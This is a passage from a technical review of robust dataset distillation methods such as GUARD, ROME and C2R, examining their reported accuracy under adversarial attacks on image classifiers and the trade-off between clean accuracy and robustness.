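Xue and colleagues tested GUARD and SRe2L with a ResNet-18, and tested trajectory matching and its lower-memory version, TESLA, with the convolutional networks from the original papers. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

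| Dataset and IPC | SRe2L | GUARD | Trajectory matching | TESLA | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 1 | 12.12% | 15.81% | 1.40% | 22.16% | 10% |
| ImageNette, 10 | 4.99% | 19.69% | 33.72% | 24.48% | 10% |
| ImageNette, 50 | 12.91% | 42.47% | 35.46% | 27.21% | 10% |
| ImageNette, 100 | 17.93% | 64.84% | 39.46% | 28.99% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 0.66% | 0.74% | 1.76% | 2.78% | 0.5% |
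| Tiny ImageNet, 10 | 0.79% | 4.91% | 2.44% | 6.16% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 | 0.16% | 13.84% | 3.52% | 10.01% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 | 0.19% | 12.76% | 6.75% | 11.57% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, 10 | 0.34% | 3.33% | | | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, 50 | 0.47% | 7.03% | | | 0.1% |

GUARD beats SRe2L in every row. The clearest case is ImageNette at 50 IPC, where both methods have about 80% clean accuracy but GUARD's accuracy under AutoAttack is more than three times as high. On ImageNet-1K the improvement is large in relative terms, but at 50 IPC, attacks with the smallest commonly used perturbation budget still make the model misclassify more than four-fifths of the images it otherwise gets right.

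GUARD compares less favourably with trajectory matching. On ImageNette at 10 IPC, both have about 58% clean accuracy, but trajectory matching keeps 33.72% under AutoAttack and GUARD only 19.69%. TESLA also does better than GUARD there, and on Tiny ImageNet at 1 and 10 IPC. These figures contradict the claim by Xue and colleagues that GUARD "consistently outperforms" SRe2L and trajectory matching in robustness. Under PGD, GUARD keeps 23.87% at 1/255, about what Li and colleagues measured for trajectory matching at 2/255.

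The architecture may explain much of this. Trajectory matching works badly with ResNets, so Xue and colleagues used the smaller networks for it. Wu and colleagues found that such networks are often more robust than a ResNet-18 trained on the same distilled images. The table is therefore good evidence that GUARD improves SRe2L, but not that it is the most robust way to distil ImageNette. Testing GUARD's images on the small network would make the comparison fairer.

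Lai and colleagues object that these attacks are relatively weak. The objection applies to the perturbation budget, since AutoAttack is a strong test. GUARD has no published results at 4/255, the budget they use for MAT.

### How much a gradient penalty achieves

The bound contains a slope term, so penalizing the slope should also help. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing GUARD's penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, at five strengths. These are the ImageNette accuracies under AutoAttack at 1/255.

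| Training of the teacher | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SRe2L) | 12.12% | 4.99% | 12.91% |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.0001 | 6.32% | 15.62% | 35.59% |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.001 | 9.35% | 14.52% | 35.54% |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.01 | 10.17% | 15.64% | 33.52% |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.1 | 10.42% | 13.78% | 29.32% |
| Gradient penalty, strength 1 | 13.25% | 16.87% | |
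| Curvature penalty (GUARD) | 15.81% | 19.69% | 42.47% |

GUARD does best at every size, as Xue and colleagues point out. But the best gradient penalty achieves 81% of GUARD's improvement at 10 IPC and 77% at 50 IPC, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the slope hardly matters. The gradient penalty also did best at the strongest setting they tried for 1 and 10 IPC and at the weakest for 50 IPC, so a wider search might have narrowed or closed the gap.

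The penalty's strength also makes oddly little difference at 10 IPC. Accuracy stays between 13.78% and 16.87% as the strength varies by a factor of 10,000, but falls to 4.99% without the penalty. Either a very weak penalty is enough, or the runs with a penalty differed from ordinary SRe2L in some other way. Running the same code with the strength set to zero would show which.

The two penalties also do not separate slope from curvature cleanly. Halving every gradient would reduce GUARD's penalty to a quarter, so training can lower the penalty partly by making the teacher's loss flatter overall. Measuring slope and curvature in both kinds of teacher, and adding a run that combines the penalties, would show more than the present comparison does.

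### Computing time

Xue and colleagues give two very different estimates of how much time GUARD saves over adversarial training. In one test, on an A100 GPU with batches of 32 images, GUARD took 0.007 seconds per iteration and adversarial training took 2.198 seconds, about 310 times as long. In the other, they measured how much each method slowed down SRe2L on ImageNette at three image sizes.

| GPU | GUARD | Adversarial training |
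|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4.0 to 4.6 times slower | 50 to 53 times slower |
| RTX 4090 | 2.4 to 3.3 times slower | 35 to 53 times slower |

By these figures, GUARD is 11 to 16 times faster than adversarial training, consistent with the "more than 10x" on Xue and colleagues' conference poster. The factor of 310 does not match them, and Xue and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Even the smaller factor comes from comparing GUARD with a slow version of adversarial training. Compared with the usual eightfold slowdown, GUARD would be roughly two to three times faster. Xue and colleagues describe its overhead as one extra forward pass, but the penalty also requires computing the gradient at a second point and backpropagating through both gradients. This extra work is consistent with the slowdown they measured.

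### Other distillation methods and doubtful figures

Xue and colleagues also added GUARD to gradient matching and to CDA, which is related to SRe2L and meant for very large datasets. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack without and with GUARD.

| IPC | Gradient matching | SRe2L | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.33%, 14.99% | 13.43%, 18.91% | 12.63%, 18.42% |
| 10 | 31.05%, 31.84% | 18.11%, 21.58% | 14.47%, 24.04% |
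| 50 | | 24.45%, 32.24% | 21.46%, 31.96% |

SRe2L and CDA improve at every size. SRe2L at 50 IPC gains almost eight points with practically no change in clean accuracy. However, its baseline is weak, with 43.96% clean accuracy here compared with 63.28% in the results of Li and colleagues.

GUARD helps gradient matching much less. It adds less than one point at 10 IPC and lowers accuracy by more than nine points at 1 IPC. The other figures for that 1-IPC model cannot all be right, because its accuracy is 30.95% on clean images but 46.88% under PGD and 48.56% under Square Attack. These attacks search for changes that raise the loss, so they can't raise accuracy by about 16 points or more. The version published at AAAI in 2025 has the same numbers. The figures without GUARD look sound, since Wu and colleagues measured a similar 23.48% for ordinary gradient matching under AutoAttack.

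The implementation could be part of the problem. Gradient matching has no separate teacher, so GUARD adds its penalty to the loss on real images during distillation. Xue and colleagues' printed algorithm for this takes the difference between gradients with respect to the weights, but the bound concerns curvature with respect to the pixels. If the code follows the printed algorithm, this version does not penalize the curvature in the bound.

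The main results also contain errors. For GUARD on ImageNette at 10 IPC, one table gives 58.67% accuracy under the CW attack and another gives 41.47%. The higher figure is probably a copying mistake, since it exceeds the model's clean accuracy and matches the 50-IPC result exactly. At 100 IPC, GUARD has 64.84% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 57.50% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be about as strong or stronger. At 10 IPC, accuracy is 19.69% under AutoAttack, 23.87% under PGD and 44.07% under Square Attack, which is more believable because one would expect this order without gradient masking.

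Neither Li and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues tested GUARD, although both discuss it, so their results provide no independent check on these numbers.

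## Aligning the features of clean and adversarial images

GUARD trains its teacher without adversarial examples, whereas ROME and C2R use them to adjust the synthetic images. Both ROME and C2R work on the features in a network's last layers. An attack succeeds by moving an image's features towards those of another class. If the synthetic images mostly contain features that attacks barely move, a network trained on them in the ordinary way may learn to rely on those features.

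### ROME and the information bottleneck

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, start from the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding how much of its input a model should keep. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for its label and $Z$ for the features. The principle looks for features that achieve

$$\max_{Z}\; I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z).$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. The term $I(Y;Z)$ rewards features that predict the label, while $I(X;Z)$ penalizes features for retaining details of the image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes about 3.3 bits, while a raw CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, so in principle the features can discard almost everything in the image.

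*Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (2022) studies features inside a network, not distilled datasets, and uses the same formula to sort those features. It counts a feature as robust if the feature still predicts the label when its value varies a lot.

Compression alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because a fragile pattern can be cheap to keep. The faint brightness pattern described earlier identified the class 99.7% of the time and would cost at most one bit. ROME therefore changes the penalty:

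$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z\mid\hat X).$$

Here $X$ denotes the synthetic images and $\hat X$ the adversarially perturbed real images. The new penalty applies only to information about the synthetic images that the perturbed images don't already provide. It therefore penalizes details that an attack on real images removes, but adds no penalty for features that remain after the attack.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a deep network, so Zhou and colleagues replace them with two losses. The performance term is the ordinary classification loss of a robust model $f$, trained beforehand, on the synthetic images:

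$$L_{\text{perf}}=\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x\in S_c}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_c,f(x)\big).$$

$S_c$ contains the synthetic images of class $c$, $y_c$ is their label and CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. A robust model makes little use of fragile patterns, so adding them to an image should hardly lower this loss. Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to make their robustified images.

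The robustness term compares average features, one class at a time:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\sum_{c}\Big\|\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x\in S_c}e(x)-\frac{1}{|\hat D_c|}\sum_{\hat x\in\hat D_c}e(\hat x)\Big\|^{2},$$

where $e$ gives the output of the network's embedding layer and $\hat D_c$ is a sample of perturbed real images of class $c$. This is close to distribution matching, except that the real images have been through an attack first. ROME adjusts the synthetic images to lower $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{perf}}+\alpha L_{\text{rob}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

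The gap between averages is a loose substitute for the information term. Zhou and colleagues derive it from Pinsker's inequality, by which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The information penalty is meant to keep the divergence small, but the inequality gives only a lower limit, so the divergence can be large even when the total variation distance is small. A small gap between averages guarantees even less. For example, if each feature is a single number, the synthetic images of a class might have the values 1 and 3, and the perturbed real images $-4$ and 8. Both pairs average 2, so the loss is zero, although the values are far apart.

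On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest gains that Zhou and colleagues report in any setting are nearly 40% under white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the network's weights, and nearly 35% under black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot. These are gains in the improved robustness ratio (I-RR), not in accuracy. I-RR is a score that refines the ratio Zhou and colleagues had introduced with BEARD. The accuracies that Li and colleagues later measured for ROME are more useful here.

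In those measurements, ROME's CIFAR-10 set at 10 IPC gives 47.94% clean accuracy. Xue and colleagues saw clean accuracy collapse when they used an adversarially trained teacher in SRe2L. The datasets and networks differ, but ROME's result makes it less likely that robust models are inherently unsuitable for guiding the creation of synthetic images. ROME compares its images with real ones throughout, which SRe2L's recover step never does.

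### Robust margins and the images nearest the boundary

Li and colleagues object that this kind of alignment relies on averaging, which gives every adversarial example the same weight, however close it is to being misclassified. They also object that matching each class to itself does nothing to keep different classes apart. They say ROME's robustness term compares synthetic images with perturbed synthetic images, but it compares them with perturbed real images. Both objections apply to either version, because both match averages.

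Their method, C2R (Contrastive Curriculum for Robust Dataset Distillation), is built around the robust margin, which is positive when an image withstands every allowed attack. Let $f_k(x)$ be the network's output for class $k$. The lead of the correct class $y$ on an image, and the smallest lead that an allowed perturbation can leave, are

$$g(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x),\qquad m(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}g(x+\delta).$$

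The robust hinge turns the margin $m(x)$ into a loss:

$$v(x)=\max\{0,\,1-m(x)\}.$$

An image with a robust margin of at least 1 adds nothing to the loss. Below 1, the loss grows as the margin shrinks, so if any image has a margin below 1, the image with the largest hinge loss is the one with the smallest margin.

C2R estimates the margin by attacking the image and measuring the lead that remains. The hinge at that estimate is the image's perturbation score. Take three images:

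| Image | Lead before the attack | Lead after the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

C2R would process them in the order C, B, A. C comes before B because the attack lowers C's lead more than B's. Without the attack, B would have looked the most vulnerable.

The average lead after the attack is 1.1, although the attack succeeds on one image in three. Suppose one update to the synthetic data would raise A's lead by 0.9 and another would raise C's by 0.3. The first would raise the average to 1.4, but the attack would still succeed on C. The second would raise the average only to 1.2, but all three images would then withstand the attack. Maximizing the average lead would favor the first update. Minimizing the average hinge would not, because A's hinge is already zero.

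The argument for concentrating on the smallest margin is weaker. Li and colleagues write that the minimum margin governs robust risk, but robust risk is the share of images with a margin of zero or less, however far below zero. If the leads of A, B and C were 3, $-0.1$ and $-3$, their scores would be 0, 1.1 and 4, so C would still come first. Yet raising C's lead by 0.3 would leave it misclassified, while the same gain would be enough to correct B. When a model misclassifies most attacked images, as all of these models do, many of the highest-scoring images are probably ones that no realistic update can correct. A schedule that gave priority to margins just below zero might work better.

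The scores also depend on the attack. An attack may not find the worst perturbation, so it can overestimate the margin but never underestimate it. An image that withstands a weak attack gets a low score even if a stronger attack would succeed.

### What the ordering changes

C2R uses the scores to sort examples from hard to easy before forming batches. In the printed algorithm, every batch gets one update and hard examples get no extra loss, so they come earlier but have the same weight as easy ones. This doesn't match an appendix in which Li and colleagues describe the schedule as equivalent to a weighted loss whose weights grow with the score. The order could still matter, because each update changes the images and the network that the next batch uses.

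The text and the algorithm also differ on which images get scores. In the text, C2R scores the synthetic images. In the algorithm, it draws a batch of real images, attacks and sorts them, then picks synthetic images with matching labels. It computes the classification loss, and apparently the contrastive loss, on the synthetic images alone. If the algorithm is read literally, the real images would affect the update only through the order of the class labels. Most of what the synthetic images contain about the real data would then have to come from their starting values or from a network trained on real data beforehand. Li and colleagues have released their code, which should show which version they ran.

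### A cheaper attack

Attacking every image afresh in each round of distillation takes many gradient computations. C2R reduces the number with line-search PGD, or LS-PGD:

1. Recall the perturbation saved from the last attack on the same image.
2. Reuse it if the network's loss on the perturbed image has not fallen since.
3. Otherwise, compute one gradient and take the sign of each entry as the direction to move.
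4. Try two or three step sizes in that direction, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and bring any pixel that has moved too far back within the budget.
5. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

LS-PGD needs only a forward pass to try each step size, so it uses at most one backward pass per image, whereas PGD uses one per round. Because the list includes PGD's usual step size, LS-PGD always does at least as well as a single round of PGD from the same starting point, but it may do worse than ten rounds. If an old perturbation stays just as harmful while the network develops a worse weakness elsewhere, LS-PGD won't look for the new weakness.

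Li and colleagues ran C2R at 10 IPC with ordinary PGD and with LS-PGD. The average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.63% with ordinary PGD and 28.41% with LS-PGD, and LS-PGD was also about 0.2 points lower on each of three other datasets. LS-PGD made distillation 1.4 times faster. That speedup is reasonable for the accuracy lost, but it is smaller than the "fraction of the cost" in their text suggests, probably because much of the computation goes to other parts of the method.

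### The contrastive loss

To keep classes apart, C2R replaces ROME's comparison of averages with a contrastive loss, which compares individual images. For an image $i$, let $P(i)$ contain its own adversarial version and all other images of its class, clean and adversarial. Let $A(i)$ contain everything in $P(i)$ and the images of all other classes. With $s_{ia}$ as the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $a$, and $M$ images in the batch, the loss is

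$$L_{\text{CRL}}=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{a\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}{\sum_{b\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ib}/\tau)}.$$

The numerator rewards similarity between an image and its adversarial version or another image of its class. The denominator penalizes similarity to images of other classes. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images from other classes.

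Suppose $\tau=0.1$, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own adversarial version and 0.6 to one image of another class. With only these two in the comparison, the loss is about 0.13. If the similarity to the other image rises to 0.75, the loss rises to 0.47. An image with a similarity of 0.1 would contribute only about 0.001. The loss thus acts mainly on the classes most likely to overtake the correct one, which determine the robust margin.

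However, the loss is only indirectly connected to the margin. The margin depends on the network's outputs, while the loss depends on angles between features, and a network can turn the same features into outputs in many ways. The loss also pulls all images of a class together, including clean ones, so it can remove variety within the class, which is Li and colleagues' own objection to matching averages. With one image per class (1 IPC), a synthetic image can be pulled only towards its own adversarial version, unless the batch repeats the image.

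Comparing every pair in a batch would be slow, so C2R keeps a queue of recent features for each class and retrieves only the $k$ negatives most similar to each image. For a batch of 256 images and $k=10$, this reduces 65,536 comparisons to 2,560. To find the negatives quickly, C2R compares shortened versions of the features, made with a fixed random projection. It adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary classification loss on the synthetic images, with a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the size of the synthetic set.

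### Whether margins on synthetic images carry over to real ones

If C2R succeeds in widening the margins around its synthetic images, real test images don't necessarily benefit. A simple bound shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the lead $g$ can change by at most $K$ for each unit of Euclidean distance. If a synthetic image has a robust margin $m$, a test image of the same class at distance $r$ has a robust margin of at least

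$$m-Kr.$$

An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a distance of about 0.43. Two images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart, roughly 25 times as far. If an attack can lower the lead by 1, then $K$ is at least 2.3, and over a distance of 11 the lead could fall by about 25. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for the test image unless the synthetic margin is above 25.

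If real networks changed at the maximum rate in every direction, ordinary distillation would not work either. Training on a few synthetic images does teach a network to classify unfamiliar ones, so some robustness might carry over in the same way. But the margin argument doesn't explain why it should, and it concerns the network used during distillation, while the user trains a new one without attacks. The new network only has to fit the unperturbed synthetic images, and it can do so with small robust margins.

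Li and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes what the method optimizes and is not a "measurement claim", and they leave statistics on robust margins to future work. But elsewhere in the appendix, they write that their method enlarges the smallest robust margin even under stronger attacks. Robust accuracy isn't enough to confirm this, because it counts only how many margins are above zero. For any model that misclassifies even one clean test image, the smallest margin over the test set is negative. It would be more useful to compare the whole distribution of margins, on both synthetic and test images, for networks newly trained on each distilled set.

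### Results and ablation

The main tests use the small convolutional network and a perturbation budget of 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, C2R has 29.12% accuracy under PGD and ROME has 24.01%. The table also includes SRe2L and D4M, the diffusion-based method, neither of which aims at robustness.

| Method, CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 37.53% | 14.94% | 13.09% |
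| D4M | 48.16% | 22.07% | 20.14% |
| ROME | 47.94% | 25.72% | 24.01% |
| C2R | 48.31% | 28.24% | 29.12% |

ROME, D4M and C2R have almost the same clean accuracy here, so clean accuracy can't explain their differences under attack. Li and colleagues report that C2R leads by an average of 2.8 percentage points across all datasets and attacks in the main tests.

Li and colleagues probably copied some of their baselines from the earlier benchmark by Wu and colleagues. SRe2L's clean and PGD accuracies on CIFAR-10 match the benchmark's to two decimals at all five set sizes. The benchmark tested SRe2L on a ResNet-18, which may account for some of SRe2L's low robustness. D4M's figures also match the benchmark, but it tested D4M on the same small network that Li and colleagues used.

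To find out which parts of C2R help, Li and colleagues removed the hard-to-easy ordering, the contrastive loss or both. The figures are average robust accuracies at 10 IPC and 2/255.

| Ordering | Contrastive loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 24.81% | 9.40% | 1.43% | 23.76% |
| Yes | No | 26.73% | 11.45% | 2.73% | 25.27% |
| No | Yes | 26.04% | 10.98% | 2.10% | 24.65% |
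| Yes | Yes | 28.41% | 12.30% | 3.74% | 26.62% |

Each component helps on every dataset. The ordering helps more than the contrastive loss, which is surprising because the ordering neither adds a loss nor changes how much each example counts.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the values in the row without either component equal ROME's average over FGSM, PGD, CW, VMI-FGSM and Jitter, apart from rounding differences of less than 0.01 points. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have used ROME's results for this row instead of testing C2R with both components removed. C2R may differ from ROME in other ways, such as how its network is trained, and those differences would add to the apparent benefit of each component. The matching averages also show that the ablation leaves out AutoAttack.

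On the ImageNet subsets, Li and colleagues compare C2R only with ordinary trajectory matching. At 10 IPC, C2R raises accuracy under PGD from 23.6% to 26.1% on ImageNette and from 4.0% to 7.4% on ImageWoof, but clean accuracy is about two points lower on both. The gains shrink to 0.5 and 0.3 points when the perturbation budget is 4/255.

### Most of the lead over D4M disappears under AutoAttack

The appendix gives AutoAttack results for the three datasets in the main comparison. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 10 IPC.

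| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4M | 32.19% | 18.51% | 10.23% | 5.07% |
| ROME | 28.89% | 16.10% | 5.84% | 2.03% |
| C2R | 30.56% | 18.95% | 6.38% | 2.31% |

At a budget of 2/255, C2R's lead over D4M falls from nine points under PGD to less than half a point. D4M has no robustness objective, yet it is ahead of C2R at the other three budgets and beats ROME at all four. D4M's lead over C2R is easy to miss in the appendix table, which lists C2R's improvement over the next-best method as "+0.00" where C2R is behind.

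This comparison is less favourable to C2R than most. C2R beats D4M under AutoAttack in 50 of 60 cases, which cover three datasets, five set sizes and four budgets. It wins every case on CIFAR-100, for example with 7.03% against 3.70% at 10 IPC and a budget of 2/255. It loses only on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly at 10 IPC or more. C2R also beats ROME in all 60 cases, though often by less than a percentage point. Its design therefore seems to improve on ROME, even if the PGD results exaggerate how much robustness either method provides.

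D4M is not the strongest ordinary method on CIFAR-10 either. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, several undefended methods at 10 IPC had higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 than C2R's 18.95%. Gradient matching with random flips reached 21.76%, and DREAM exceeded 20% with a clean accuracy of about 60%. Li and colleagues follow the benchmark's protocol but may have trained their networks somewhat differently, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Even so, C2R is not clearly more robust than good ordinary distillation in this setting, and its clean accuracy is much lower than DREAM's.

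It is not certain which attack Li and colleagues ran. For "AutoAttack" they cite a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on Adaptive Auto Attack, which is a different method from the AutoAttack of Croce and colleagues. The citation may be wrong, because they describe a combination of complementary attacks with fixed settings, which fits the original AutoAttack better. D4M's results are also identical to those that Wu and colleagues report for AutoAttack. If Li and colleagues did use the adaptive attack for C2R and ROME, the comparison with D4M would mix two attacks.

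### Signs of gradient masking or a weak attack

C2R has an unusually large gap between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. The table shows this gap in percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| IPC | D4M | ROME | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 6.05 | 8.71 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 7.91 | 10.17 |
| 30 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 6.00 |
| 50 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 4.55 |

For D4M, PGD finds nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack does. But at 10 IPC, C2R's and ROME's models misclassify under AutoAttack about a third of the images they classify correctly under PGD. For C2R on CIFAR-100, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack also grows with the size of the distilled set, reaching 6.12 points at 50 IPC, almost half the accuracy under PGD.

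Another warning sign is that C2R's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is higher under PGD than under the one-step FGSM at 1, 5, 10 and 30 IPC, though by at most 0.88 points. The same reversal occurs on ImageWoof and ImageSquawk at 1 IPC. ROME and D4M show no reversal at 2/255 on any of the three main datasets.

Gradient masking would explain both signs, but C2R's networks keep much of their PGD accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, so any masking is much less severe than in the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on adv-KIP images.

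PGD's step size may also explain the reversal. The benchmark uses steps of 2/255. At a budget of 2/255, a single step can move a pixel from its original value to the limit of its allowed change, so PGD jumps between extremes and cannot settle in between. At 4/255, where the steps are smaller relative to the budget, PGD again lowers C2R's CIFAR-10 accuracy more than FGSM does at every set size, which fits the idea that the attack was too coarse. But step size can't explain all of the reversals, because they return for larger sets at 8/255. At 50 IPC, C2R has 2.58% accuracy under PGD, 0.91% under FGSM and 0.17% under CW, and ROME shows the same pattern.

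A PGD attack with smaller steps, more iterations and several random starts would show how much of the gap comes from poor settings. Running the four parts of AutoAttack separately, as Tsilivis and colleagues did, would help identify any gradient masking. Li and colleagues list Square Attack, which needs no gradients, among their attacks, but their tables give no separate results for it.

Published defences have often failed under better attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the original papers had tried to design attacks specific to each defence. In *fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre*, Carlini (2024) examined a defence that a major security conference had accepted in 2024, and traced its apparent robustness to gradient masking caused by a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced its robust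 accuracy to 0%. Nothing comparable has emerged for C2R, but these cases are a good reason to rely on its AutoAttack results instead of its PGD results.

The choice of attack also affects how the results are explained. Li and colleagues observe that robust accuracy falls slightly as the distilled set grows from 10 to 50 IPC, and suggest that this is because a denser set has more overlap near the class boundaries. On CIFAR-10, C2R's accuracy falls from 29.12% to 27.04% under PGD but rises from 18.95% to 22.49% under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack is the better measure, robust accuracy does not fall at this budget, and the overlap explanation is not needed.

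### Larger budgets

With larger distilled sets, C2R's CIFAR-10 models mostly score below 10% under attack, which is worse than always predicting the same class. At 10 images per class (IPC), C2R has 6.84% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 0.88% at 8/255. The exception is the smallest set, 1 IPC, where C2R has 35.04% clean accuracy and 13.36% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 12.24% for ROME and 1.93% for D4M under the same attack.

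MAT, the trajectory-matching method of Lai and colleagues, allows a comparison at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and IPC | MAT | C2R |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 35.96%, 14.33% | 35.04%, 14.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 53.04%, 11.85% | 48.31%, 6.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 62.86%, 10.72% | 64.73%, 4.93% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 17.58%, 4.11% | 14.33%, 3.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 34.21%, 4.53% | 37.12%, 2.46% |
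| CIFAR-100, 50 | 39.52%, 3.98% | 48.25%, 1.63% |

The methods perform almost equally at 1 IPC, but MAT keeps more accuracy under attack with larger sets. On Tiny ImageNet at 2/255, C2R does better than MAT, with 3.83% against 1.67% at 10 IPC and 4.92% against 4.21% at 50 IPC. The two groups used different training settings, so these results don't rank the methods reliably. MAT also has an advantage at 4/255 on the CIFAR datasets because its experts were trained against attacks of that size. C2R's tables show the same clean accuracies for every budget, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested one distilled set at all of them. A C2R set optimized against larger perturbations might do better at 4/255.

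C2R also does somewhat better than RDD, a distillation method designed for distribution shift, when test images are noisy, blurred or inverted. On CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, accuracy on blurred images is 42.2% for C2R and 39.0% for RDD. Li and colleagues used RDD's experimental settings for this comparison, and C2R's clean accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 48.31% in their main tests. Attacking the models from this experiment would show whether these settings also improve C2R's robustness or only its clean accuracy.

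## The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on distilled data

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's clean accuracy, as it did in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The effect of robust distillation is less predictable. Some distilled sets that make models more robust also raise their clean accuracy, while others lower it.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. As in the theorem of Wu, Li and colleagues, the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

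$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\mu y,1).$$

With $p=0.95$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with $d=10{,}000$ and $\mu=0.03$, the average of all the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may move every feature by $2\mu$, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class, but barely changes the strong one.

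The limit on robustness comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. This happens on the 5% of clean inputs where the strong feature is wrong and on the 95% of attacked inputs where it is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it has 99% clean accuracy, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, because doing so on clean data is always an error and a fifth of 5% is 1%. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of inputs.

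In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier trained on enough examples is both accurate and robust.

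Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST. They trained a classifier using only the features that correlate fairly well with the label, and it was robust without adversarial training. Adding features with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's errors under attack into two parts:

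$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Clean error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. If the attack finds every adversarial example, boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

The equation does not by itself imply a trade-off, since a better model could lower both terms. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this is impossible. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50%, but its robust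 error is also only 50%.

Their training method, TRADES, puts an adjustable weight on the boundary term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$. The first loss compares that prediction with the label, and the second compares it with the prediction for the attacked image. Raising $\beta$ gives stable predictions more weight relative to correct ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 at several values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

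| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

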